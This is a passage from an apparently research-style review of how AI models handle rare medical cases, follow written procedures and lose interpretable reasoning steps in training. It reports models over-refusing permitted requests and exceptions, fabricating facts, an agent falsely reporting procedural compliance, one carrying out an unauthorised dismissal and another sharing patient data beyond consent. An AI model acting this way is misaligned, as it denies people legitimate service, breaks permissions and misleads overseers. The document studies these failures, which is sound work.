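The reports do not describe how Waymo trained the software involved, so none of this is evidence that imitation learning caused the incidents. Waymo told federal regulators that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". In the Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes prioritised avoiding another hazard. Missing a closure sign is a failure to detect that the situation is unusual, whereas software that steers into a closed lane to avoid something else may have detected the closure but ranked the dangers wrongly. Either mistake could occur in software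 that imitates drivers, follows hand-written rules or combines the two.

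## Rare and atypical cases in medicine

Medicine is a good field for studying expert judgement in models because it has written guidelines for most conditions and a century of published cases in which experts explain their reasoning. But tests of unusual cases often mix three problems. Some patients have a *rare disease*, and the difficulty is thinking of it at all. Others have a common disease with an *atypical presentation*, such as a heart attack that causes nausea but no chest pain. For others, the diagnosis is clear but *the standard action would be wrong*, such as giving iron tablets to a tired woman who knows she has haemochromatosis.

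A model can be good at answering questions about rare diseases but bad at recognizing when a standard treatment would harm a patient. Textbooks and case reports describe thousands of rare diseases, so a model may answer questions about them better than most doctors can. But much of the same text recommends standard treatments without listing every kind of patient they would harm.

Tests of everyday decisions reveal little about any of the three. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* compared models' advice with the decisions of specialist panels on cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. The models generally agreed with the panels 60% to 70% of the time. But 77 of the panels' 107 decisions were for chemotherapy, so a program that always recommended chemotherapy would have chosen the same type of treatment as the panels 72%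 of the time.

### Questions that punish the habitual answer

Psychologists use the name *Einstellung effect* for people's tendency to stick with a familiar method when a problem needs another one. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 multiple-choice questions to provoke this effect in language models. They built the questions, known together as mARC-QA, in three ways:

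- A familiar clue appears with a fact that rules out the familiar answer. A patient on blood thinners seems likely to have a brain haemorrhage, for example, but the question states that this patient has no brain.
- A common treatment looks reasonable, but a key piece of information is missing, and the right answer is to get it first.
- A test result is at or just past the usual threshold for treatment, but something about the patient means that the threshold does not apply.

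Kim and colleagues' questions need little specialist knowledge. They kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it. Five other physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. One question was about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb. o1 followed the routine of repeating a doubtful measurement and justified this by citing a special forehead cuff, which does not exist.

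The researchers also ran each question 15 times with tiny changes to the patient's age. The models tended to repeat their wrong answers, so a developer who took agreement between runs as a sign of reliability would have trusted them too much.

The physicians averaged 36% on the 20 questions that most of them got wrong and 73% on the other 80. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on those 20, and its overall score implies about 52% on the rest, so how difficult physicians found a question had almost no bearing on whether the model got it wrong. A doctor who checks a model's advice only when a case seems hard would miss many of its mistakes.

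These scores are a poor guide to current models, because Kim and colleagues tested only models available by December 2024, on questions designed to mislead models. But the habit persisted in the next generation. *MedEinst* (2026) tested models on diagnoses where one key piece of evidence contradicts the habitual answer, and classified the failures of three of them, including GPT-5. Sometimes a model's reasoning never mentioned the evidence, and sometimes it mentioned the evidence but still settled on the most likely disease. More advanced models such as GPT-5 also invented mechanisms to make the evidence fit the wrong diagnosis. This last failure is probably the hardest for a human reviewer to catch, because the reasoning appears to account for all the evidence.

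*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) found that models seemed to have the relevant clinical knowledge but applied it through rigid shortcuts, such as splitting a condition that involves several factors into pairs. Checking drugs two at a time can miss a danger that comes from combining three.

### Expert-written tasks

A task with just such a combination appears in Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*. Practising clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios and an ideal answer to each, then broke the answers down into 184 criteria. Three models from 2026 met these shares of them:

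| Type of criterion | Number | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 8 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Safety | 67 | 38.8% | 40.3% | 44.8% |
| Reasoning | 123 | 28.5% | 30.9% | 42.3% |

In one scenario, a patient was taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a diuretic and the blood-pressure drug losartan, which can together cause kidney failure. The failing kidneys then cleared aspirin-like drugs more slowly, which worsened a poisoning that looked like pneumonia. None of the three models worked out this sequence. In another scenario, doctors had admitted a patient for heart failure, but a blood marker had since fallen from 1,240 to 680, which was evidence against continuing fluid overload. All three models kept the admission diagnosis. They also failed to state that a patient with a ruptured aorta should not receive resuscitation if his heart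 stopped on the way to another hospital.

The contrast in the table is less dramatic than it looks. The 87.5% is seven out of eight criteria, and the researchers kept a scenario only if the three models averaged below 60% on it. Every model missed the same 55 of the 108 most important criteria, but 33 of those 55 came from a single scenario. Without that scenario, the share that every model missed falls from 51% to 31%. No doctors took the test.

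In that scenario, a woman pregnant with twins has severe asthma and dangerously high blood pressure from pre-eclampsia. Labetalol is a standard treatment for the blood pressure but can narrow the airways. The models ruled it out, while the clinician wanted them to assess the asthma and weigh the two risks. Their answers included the exception but treated it as another fixed rule. A cautious doctor might also rule out labetalol, though, and the answer key depends on the view of one clinician and a reviewer.

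#### How much should a new fact change the answer?

Medical schools test this kind of weighing with the *script concordance test*. As *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes it, the candidate reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, receives a new fact, and rates how the fact affects that option. For example, a doctor might be considering iron for a tired woman and then learn that her brother has haemochromatosis. The candidate might rate iron on a five-point scale from much less appropriate to much more appropriate.

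Experts may disagree, so the usual scoring gives partial credit:

$$\text{credit} = \frac{\text{experts who chose this rating}}{\text{experts who chose the most popular rating}}$$

If six of ten experts choose "much less", three "somewhat less" and one "unchanged", these ratings score 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points respectively. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009), medical students averaged 52, trainee specialists 71 and specialists 77, so the scores seem to reflect experience.

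Ismail and colleagues describe a similar test of language models, ER-Reason, which uses real notes from emergency departments. Models that reasoned before answering did not reliably beat those that answered directly, and accuracy fell as evidence accumulated, perhaps because an early misjudgement affected later judgements. A perfect score would be an unreasonable standard because the physicians' ratings of the final diagnosis matched exactly only 52.6% of the time.

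### When the patient's account is unusual

An ordinary disease can also look strange because of how the patient describes it. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a language model retell 1,000 exam cases in a clinical voice, in the voice of someone under financial strain, and in one shaped by family and tradition. Three physicians checked 100 of the cases and found no fact missing or changed. Twelve open models with up to 24 billion parameters averaged 63.5% on the clinical versions, 54.6% on the financial ones and 53.1% on the cultural ones.

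One patient had Pick's disease, a form of dementia. When the text stated "no hallucinations", 8 of 11 models chose the right diagnosis, but when the patient instead explained that he did not see phantoms or spirits, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

Singh and colleagues then had the models restate the patient's account before answering, either as ordinary clinical prose or by filling in a fixed form:

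| Method (average of 11 models) | Clinical voice | Other two voices |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% |
| Rewrite as prose, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% |
| Fill in a form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% |

The form had no field for home remedies or things the patient had been exposed to, so it could lose the one detail that made a case unusual. This loss cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy fell even more for the clinical versions, which contained few such details. Prose was also imperfect, because the models sometimes added plausible details of their own. The retellings in the patients' voices were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and the models were small, so the effect may differ in size in the best current systems.

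Patients can also be unusual in how they understand a model's reply. In *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) imagine a man with paranoid schizophrenia who writes that a drug cartel is after him. Advice to contact the police would be sensible for most people but could strengthen this man's delusion. They argue that fine-tuning can reduce the problem but not eliminate it, though they offer no measurements. A model that asked a few questions first might do better than they expect.

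### Deciding what to ask

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 32 models on 20 complex blood-cancer cases. The models had to request the facts they needed, which most exam questions provide. Each case had three rounds, from the first appointment to the long-term treatment plan. In each round, the model could request one item at a time before giving a diagnosis and recommending treatment.

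The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, where they often stopped after one or two requests. They did not obtain genetic results that were critical for choosing a treatment. Models that obtained more of the information also scored higher (correlation 0.69), although better models may also make better requests.

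When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, it reached a fully correct one by the final round only 34.4% of the time. Newer models did better overall, and Opus 4.6 recovered in seven of eight such cases. Many correct diagnoses later became "partially correct", mostly because the last round required an exact genetic subtype.

These errors were hard to detect from the models' written reasoning. On a scale used to grade doctors' reasoning, 91% of the models' reasoning traces met the proposed threshold for high quality. Models with better traces did tend to get better results (a correlation of 0.56), but a model can explain the data it has very well and never request the test that would change its conclusion. Braitsch and colleagues compare these errors to those of novice doctors but give no scores for doctors on the same cases.

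#### Microsoft's virtual panel

Microsoft has much stronger results on a test of the same general kind. Nori, Daswani and colleagues, in *SDBench*, describe how it works:

1. The system receives a short summary of a patient that does not reveal the diagnosis.
2. It asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.
3. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case. It returns the real answer or test result if the case includes one and otherwise makes up a realistic one.
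4. Once the system commits, a third model grades its diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or 5 counts as correct.

Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses. Another picks up to three tests per round, preferring those that would distinguish between the diagnoses. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions. They confer again after each round of results.

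According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), this system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it was right in 80%, against 47% for physicians. A column by a Chinese outlet, 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), gives further figures for the 304 journal cases:

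| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with reference materials | about 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 as a panel of five | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| Panel with a spending limit | 80.9% | $2,241 |

The procedure added only 4.3 percentage points. GPT-5 alone had about nine-tenths of the panel's lead over the physicians, so most of that lead came from the model's general training. The procedure mainly reduced waste, cutting the cost by about a third.

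The panel did sometimes solve an unusual case that GPT-5 alone had not. One patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on the nerves, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation. The panel linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, tested the patient's vitamin C and found scurvy. This is the kind of result one would hope for from a step that makes someone look for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

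Oddly, GPT-5 spent a lot on tests, while the models in the blood-cancer study asked for too little. The sharpest drop in that study came in the last round, when the models already had a diagnosis they could stick to, whereas Microsoft's cases begin without one.

The physicians had a harder task than they would at work because they were mostly generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would refer such patients to specialists or a team. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the 21 doctors in an earlier version of the comparison, who scored 19.9%, also could not use search engines or textbooks. Even so, a lead of more than 40 points is too large to attribute to missing colleagues without evidence.

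#### What simulated cases leave out

Journal cases have already been solved and were chosen because they were instructive. They do little to penalise a system that leans towards exotic diseases, although the emergency cases are some check on this. The gatekeeper also answers at once and from a complete record. A real patient may forget things, misunderstand the question or, like the woman with undiagnosed haemochromatosis, never have had the test that matters. If a system orders an unusual test that the patient's doctors never ordered, the simulation makes up the result, so it can't show whether ordering the test was a good idea.

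The score also covers only the diagnosis and the cost of reaching it. A system could diagnose every disease correctly and still recommend the standard treatment to a patient whom that treatment would harm. Microsoft's results are therefore strong evidence about diagnosing rare diseases and atypical presentations, but they provide hardly any evidence about recognizing when a patient should not get the standard treatment.

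Satalkin (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, also scored tests and treatment, using 150 invented primary-care consultations in Polish. A medical system called Doctorina ranked the reference diagnosis first in 82% of consultations, and eight physicians did so in 57%. For initial treatment, Doctorina scored 83.7 on average and the physicians 61.2. The general models Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Doctorina on tests and treatment. The consultations were not selected for being rare or atypical, but the results make it hard to argue that current models are good only at naming diseases.

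Microsoft plans to test its system on real patients at a Boston hospital. According to 字母榜, Google has already tried its own medical interviewer there with 98 patients, but only to take histories before appointments, with a doctor watching each conversation.

### Patients whom specialists could not diagnose

In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) describe Dr. CaBot, a system they built to write up a case as an expert would for colleagues. It first retrieves two similar cases from a library of more than 6,000, as examples of expert reasoning. It then runs up to 25 searches of 1.6 million medical journal abstracts before writing its discussion.

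Five physicians read discussions of 31 cases, one by CaBot and one by the original expert, and tried to identify which was which. They were right only 26% of the time. Buckley and colleagues conclude that the physicians could not tell the two apart, but guessing would have made them right about half the time. They apparently noticed a difference and took the better-looking text for the human one. They also rated CaBot higher for quality, justification, citations and how well it would engage learners. These results are impressive, but they are mostly about the form of expert reasoning.

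A harder test used referral letters for 72 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for people whose illness remains unexplained after extensive examination. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 63.9% of cases, but for 46 of the patients the "correct" answer was only the network's leading hypothesis. Among the 26 with a diagnosis from the network's full evaluation, CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 50%. Some letters mentioned the eventual diagnosis. In a set of 26 cases where the letter did not, CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 30.8% and put the right diagnosis first in six.

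Six correct diagnoses out of 26 is still remarkable for patients whose own doctors had not found the answer, especially from a letter alone. A second opinion that is right this often could be well worth having if the wrong suggestions are easy to follow up.

When Buckley and colleagues revealed the events of a case one by one, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 rose by 28 percentage points between the first event and the fifth, so the decline in ER-Reason is not a general rule. When they removed normal findings that a doctor has to look for deliberately, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes, the models' first choices became about 2% to 3% less accurate. Checks with normal results, which surgeons often left out when they taught, evidently provide some information, though not much in these cases.

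### Prompted to reason like experts, or trained to

CaBot and MAI-DxO each run an existing, unchanged model through a procedure their developers wrote, so neither learned its steps by imitation. CaBot comes closer to imitation because it has two expert cases to follow each time, but this again raises the Dreyfuses' question of what makes two cases similar. CaBot scored 81% on text questions and o3 alone scored 76%, but CaBot could also search the literature, so the expert examples may account for little of the difference.

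The underlying general models learned from enormous amounts of text, which probably includes many published cases with the experts' reasoning. Nobody outside the companies can separate the effect of those cases from that of the rest of the training text. The high scores therefore show that a model can do well on rare diseases after broad training, but not whether fine-tuning it on one group of experts' steps would improve or worsen its performance.

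Models with extra medical training have not done well on the tests of flexibility. Medalpaca and two versions of Meditron scored close to zero on mARC-QA because their answers strayed from the questions, although they do moderately well on ordinary medical exams. In the study of patients' voices, Google's small medical model MedGemma had the second-largest loss of accuracy among the twelve models. These results resemble the rigidity of heavily fine-tuned models in the letter puzzles. But neither study compared the models with their versions before medical training, and Medalpaca and Meditron learned largely from papers, guidelines and question-and-answer pairs rather than records of experts working through patients' cases.

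Mayo Clinic and Microsoft are building a model from the clinic's expertise and data. Developers could use the clinic's records to compare how models trained with and without the doctors' reasoning perform in cases where the usual treatment was wrong.

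## Following written procedures when a case does not fit

Developers often give an expert's procedure to a model as a document instead of training the model on it. The model is usually an *agent*, a model that acts through software tools such as email and databases, and it reads the procedure along with each request. People can read and edit the steps directly. If Ought's iron procedure harmed somebody, its author could add "measure the person's iron stores" in a minute, without collecting new demonstrations.

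A written procedure leaves out as much as any other description of expert work, and an agent has to apply it to cases that its author did not foresee. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that expenses above $250 need a manager's approval. An experienced clerk knows how the company treats a claim for exactly $250 and where to look up the manager, but the document usually includes neither. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real clinic's instructions for registering patients, which tell staff to verify insurance in two separate steps and never explain how. Staff who know the work would probably see the second check as a precaution, but the instructions were ambiguous to the models.

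### Industrial procedures and company handbooks

Amazon's *SOP-Bench* is named after *standard operating procedures*, the usual business term for such documents. Its 2,411 tasks cover 12 fields, including aircraft inspection and dangerous goods. Experts wrote the procedures, a language model produced the software tools and test data, and experts checked the results. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, completed 72.4% of tasks on average. The best result on each procedure ranged from 100% for registering patients to less than 60% for checking the identity of businesses. The first version of *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) had fewer procedures, and two types of agent averaged 27% and 48% on it.

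Extra branches in a procedure did little harm. Claude 4 Opus was right at least 95% of the time on both the easy version of a procedure for detecting referral-bonus abuse, which had three possible outcomes, and the hard version, which had seven. Unnecessary tools did more harm. On a video-labelling procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 37% with only the six tools it needed to 20.8% with 20 unnecessary tools added.

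Experts confirmed that every test case in *SOP-Bench* had an unambiguous answer that followed from the written steps, so none of the cases falls outside its procedure. The benchmark also scores only the final output, so an agent that skips a check and happens to be right gets full credit.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) graded agents much more strictly on 65 office tasks in ten fictional companies. The requests are short, such as dealing with the day's unread emails, and the rules are in a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Experts wrote ten handbooks, and every task changes details such as spending limits or who may approve a dismissal, so an agent can't rely on a version it remembers. Programs check about 13 criteria per task, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. Roughly 72% of the criteria cover things the agent must do, and the rest cover things it must not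 do.

In July 2026, the best of 30 configurations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of attempts, up from a best score of 21.9% a month earlier. These scores understate the agents' performance because an attempt had to meet every criterion to pass. If the criteria were independent, an agent that met 92% of them would pass only about 36% of attempts. Allowing one failed criterion per attempt raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 21.9% to about 46%. However, the missed criterion was often an important control, such as an approval, and a company would not accept staff missing one on each task.

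In one task, the handbook forbids staff to start an involuntary dismissal without written authorisation from one of two named people. A vice-president who is not one of the two emails an order to dismiss an employee at once. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every attempt the researchers examined. In one attempt, it searched for the authorisation, found none and went ahead.

In another task, a laboratory result was one day past its six-month limit, and the handbook required the agent to stop. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the case to the insurer without opening the result. It reported that it had worked "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure", so it had not decided to make an exception, as a doctor might, on the grounds that one day makes no medical difference. Nearly all failed attempts ended with a similar assurance, so an agent's own report is poor evidence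 that it followed the steps.

### Steps that leave no record

Some steps matter even though the final record looks the same without them. Suppose a customer phones her bank about a payment she did not authorise. If the bank requires written confirmation, American rules oblige it to tell her so during the call and give her the address to send it to. An agent that skips this step can still file the dispute correctly, but the customer may never learn that she has to confirm in writing.

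*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks of this kind in six regulated fields. The agents reached the right outcome in 69.3% of 840 runs, but reached it and completed every required step in only 13.8%. A language model judged much of the process, so the researchers compared its verdicts with an expert's on 120 runs. The judge passed 33 of these runs, the expert passed 27, and both passed 23. The judge was slightly more lenient than the expert overall, so harsh grading is unlikely to explain the low score. However, the researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge, and the expert's field was software engineering rather than financial regulation.

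In *BABA-Bench*, the test of agents acting for patients, 28% of the runs that reached every required outcome broke a rule, compared with 80% in the customer-service test. The share rose from 11% in the easiest cases to 24% in the middle group and 45% in the hardest. Harder cases had more delays, hidden contacts and missing permissions. These features do not make a case rare, but unusual cases often have them.

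Most of the permission failures concerned the patient's consent. In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter allowed the agent to contact his primary care office. The agent then booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, citing his consent to contact the primary care office. Agents had read the guidance on consent in 76% of runs. Of those runs, 29% still had a permission failure, compared with 39% of the runs in which agents had not read it. Successful runs in which agents broke a rule were longer on average than those in which they did not, so agents did not seem to be taking shortcuts.

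The researchers also gave two models a verified route through each case. The share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. The models could evidently carry out a plan already fitted to the case. They had much more trouble working out from general guidance what a particular patient needed, and in a novel case nobody has a verified route to give them.

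### Refusing what the procedure allows

These agents mostly failed by skipping a step that applied. An agent can also follow a step that does not apply, for example by refusing a customer who meets every condition. Giving an agent a written procedure can reduce the first mistake and increase the second.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, measured both on SOPBench, a customer-service benchmark unrelated to Amazon's. Each task has a label for whether the rules permit the customer's request. The researchers ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 tasks, with and without the procedure in its prompt:

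| | No procedure | Procedure in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests correctly refused | 32% | 94% |
| Permitted requests completed | 91% | 64% |

The losses were worst on tasks with many conditions to check. With the procedure in the prompt, agents completed 87% of permitted requests on tasks with the fewest conditions and 18% on tasks with ten or more. A procedure with a separate clause for every known exception could therefore make an agent refuse ordinary customers more often.

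Whether the procedure helps overall depends on how many requests the agent ought to refuse. If this share is *f* and both mistakes count equally, the agent is right equally often with and without the procedure when

$$0.91(1-f) + 0.32f = 0.64(1-f) + 0.94f$$

which gives *f* ≈ 0.30. Suppose only 5% of customers ask for something forbidden. The procedure then lowers the share of correct responses from about 88% to about 66%. It could still be worth using, but only if wrongly granting a request does at least eight times as much harm as wrongly refusing one.

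Gemini 2.5 Flash is a 2025 model, and newer models may lose less. Two of the three researchers have ties to a company that makes software for enforcing such rules. The study compared such software with the prompt, so a weak result for the prompt was in those two researchers' interest.

Procedures can also hinder an agent when nothing is forbidden. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model turn records of earlier attempts at computer tasks into short written procedures. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 59.4% of one set of tasks without a procedure, 75.5% with one based on five successful attempts, and 51.6% with one based on five failures. Most of the benefit came from keeping the agent to a reliable sequence of steps, and very little from supplying facts it lacked. The procedures failed when they were too specific or did not match the task, or when the agent followed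 them without adapting them.

*SkillsBench* (2026) reports that written procedures bring the largest gains in specialised work, and small or negative gains where the model could already come up with a good approach without them. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) advises people writing a procedure to list the cases they can think of where it does not apply.

### Exceptions that people would make

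DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) ran the clearest test of justified exceptions in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*. They gave 303 Americans, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, ten everyday scenarios, each with a simple rule and six degrees of violation. In one, a shop accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. In another, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has told you not to pay more than $10 for it, and the flour costs $10.01.

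Most people would accept the shirt (72.7%) and buy the flour (92.3%). Their answers also depended on the size of the violation. Most would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside a delivery area, but 90.6% would refuse one 15 miles outside it. The models refused nearly everything. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and degree, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

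Asking the models to reason about ethics did not help much, because they used the reasoning to justify refusing. Fine-tuning on people's yes-or-no answers reduced the average difference between GPT-4o's refusal rate and people's from 42.6 percentage points to 29.3, and fine-tuning on just 50 answers with explanations reduced it to 15.9. On scenarios outside the fine-tuning data, the difference was 23.6 points.

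For Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on plain answers worked slightly better than training on explanations. After training on explanations, the model was closer to people on unfamiliar scenarios (a gap of 15.8 points) than on the ones it had trained on (21.9 points). This could mean the model had mainly become more lenient, although the researchers report evidence against this from a further analysis.

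Agreeing with the public is different from exercising expert judgement. In another scenario, 79.1% of people would approve welfare benefits for a family earning one dollar too much, though an official might have no legal power to do so. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that professionals may follow the rules more closely. They also allowed only yes or no answers, so one reply in which GPT-4o decided not to buy the flour and to tell the friend about the price counted as a refusal. Yet asking the friend, who set the limit, is reasonable when she is easy to reach.

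The models in this study are now old, and their rigidity does not show that they failed to understand the purpose of the rules. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments in which the wording of a rule, such as a ban on shoes, conflicts with its purpose, such as keeping a floor clean. It cites earlier work in which models' judgements about who had broken such rules correlated very highly with people's. A model may therefore understand what a rule is for and still follow its wording when it has to act.

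### Whether tests reward a justified exception

Most benchmarks of written procedures measure compliance and rarely test judgement about exceptions. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that τ-bench, a widely used customer-service test, treats the policy as always right and any departure from it as an error. In *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), the instructions for writing new test conversations forbid any ending in which the agent passes the customer to a supervisor. This makes the answers easier to grade, but gives an agent no practice at recognising cases it should hand over.

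*HANDBOOK.md* goes somewhat further by including several tasks in which the right response is to stop and notify somebody, and others in which a newer instruction overrides the handbook. One task asks the agent to schedule exit interviews under a procedure whose author has since changed some details by email. An agent that follows the old text fails. However, the request tells the agent to follow the email wherever the two conflict, so the agent has to find the changes but not decide whether they are justified.

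*AgentBoundary* (2026) tests for both mistakes by keeping the tools and workflow the same and changing the facts that make an action permitted or forbidden. Contrast sets like this can also be used to test referrals. *SCOPE* (2026) includes a check that the agent brings in a person when, and only when, the case warrants it. A scoring guide in *AutoMetrics* (2025) takes off marks for both missed and needless transfers. Needless transfers waste time. In a field experiment at Alibaba, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), chats that the system handed to people for technical reasons took 19.1% longer than comparable chats that people handled from the start, with no detectable difference in customer ratings.

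A harder test would use cases that the procedure does not cover. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a way to look for them. A model lists the rules in a policy and classifies the correct answer to each test case as following from the rules, contradicting them, or concerning something they do not cover. The benchmark uses this to check that its answers are fair. Testers could instead keep the cases that the rules get wrong or do not cover, and ask several experts what they would do. Someone would have to review the cases first, because some apparent gaps turn out to be mistakes in the answer key or in the model's list of rules.

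## How a decomposition is lost or kept in training

A model that starts out working through an expert's steps may stop doing so as training continues. If developers train all its parts together on a final score, the parts can drift from their assigned roles. Developers can also train a model to give answers without the steps. Or the model may keep writing the steps while something else determines its answer.

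This does not necessarily make the answers worse. The Dreyfuses thought that human experts also stop relying on the rules they learned as beginners. But people can no longer catch a mistake in an unusual case by reading the steps.

### Training the parts together

Ought argues that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system, at least on any one measure. A developer may begin by dividing the system into sensible parts, but adjusting them all to raise the same overall score "messes with the meaning of the components", and soon nobody can interpret a part on its own.

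This happens because the score depends only on what the whole system produces. Suppose one module *g* rates how similar the participants in a study are to the patient, and another module *f* turns the rating into advice. For any reversible way *h* of recoding the ratings,

$$f(g(x)) = (f \circ h^{-1})\big(h(g(x))\big)$$

Both versions give every patient the same advice and get the same score, but in the second a high rating could mean "very different from this patient". Because the scores are equal, training does not favour the original meaning. Real drift would probably be subtler. If users like confident answers, the first module might learn to label a study "similar" whenever its results are clear. A doctor who saw that label on a trial that had excluded people like her patient would be misled.

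Ought's example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. One of its networks turns the board into an internal state, another predicts how a move changes that state, and a third estimates the state's value and suggests moves. DeepMind trained the three together, so the internal state need not correspond to anything a chess player would recognise, even though the design looks like a readable model of the game.

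Developers can limit the drift by training only one part of a system on final results. WebGPT, a question-answering system from OpenAI, learned to write its search queries this way. Developers can also use user ratings to set just a few weights in a system whose other parts have fixed roles.

Ought also suggests that a system made of separate parts could keep them separate. One part would propose changes and give reasons for them, and another would check the proposals. If a change raised the overall score but made some part's role less clear, the checker would reject it. Ought concedes that this protects only the individual system, and that it needs a fairly sharp distinction between parts that have a clear role and parts that don't.

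A commenter on Ought's post asked why the people maintaining a system would include such a rule, since they would face strong pressure to optimise the whole system for its final result. The objection seems right, because a checker can't stop the system's owner from removing it. Ought itself points out that end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing, and did much better.

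The commenter thought parts were more likely to stay separate because people reuse them. Someone building a robot arm can connect a general vision network to a general movement network through a shared description of objects, and avoid the cost of training a new system. This gives the owner a selfish reason to leave the parts alone, at least while training costs more than running the system. The argument also fits how many developers now build agents, where they call the same general model for each step without retraining it.

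### Amplify, then distil

Running a decomposition can take a lot of compute. If a system divides each question into five smaller ones, to a depth of three levels, a single answer takes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 calls to a model. Distillation can replace them with one call.

*Iterated amplification*, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed for tasks too hard for a person to judge, uses distillation repeatedly:

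1. A person *H* receives a question and divides it into smaller questions.
2. Copies of the current model *X* answer the smaller questions.
3. *H* combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. *X* trains to give that answer directly, seeing only the original question.
5. The process starts again with the improved *X*.

The first three steps are called amplification, written Amplify(*X*), and the fourth is called distillation. To save the person's time, another model learns to imitate how that person, *H*, divides questions and combines answers.

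In one of the test tasks, a table maps each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and the task is to find where a number ends up after up to 64 uses of the table. A question about 64 uses can be split into two questions about 32. Once *X* can answer those, the amplified system can answer the longer question, and *X* learns to answer it directly. Each round of this doubles the number of uses *X* can handle, so six doublings take it from one use to 64.

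Christiano and colleagues write that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training" and that the model may solve the task in a totally different way. They regard this flexibility as important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

On five tasks of this sort, the models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. They needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. That would save a great deal of an expert's time. But a hand-written program replaced the expert, so the experiments don't show that people can divide real problems in this way. The main results also cover only the kinds of question that the models trained on.

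Christiano and colleagues say that the training questions must cover all the smaller questions that come up along the way, as well as the ones people care about. This matters for rare cases because, if an unusual patient prompts a kind of sub-question that *X* has never practised, *X* will probably answer it badly. *H* may then build on the bad answer, and the next version of *X* will learn only the final result, so there will be no sub-question left for anyone to object to.

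*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the amplified system also oversees the model at intervals during training. This brings the decomposition back as a check, but the check would miss any danger that no sub-question covers.

### Removing the written steps

Instead of distilling a system of many calls, developers can take one model that writes out its reasoning and train it to stop. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, did this gradually. Their model first learned to multiply 12 by 34 by writing 48 + 360 and then 408. They then deleted the working a few symbols at a time, starting from the beginning, and kept training. With *s* symbols deleted, training minimises

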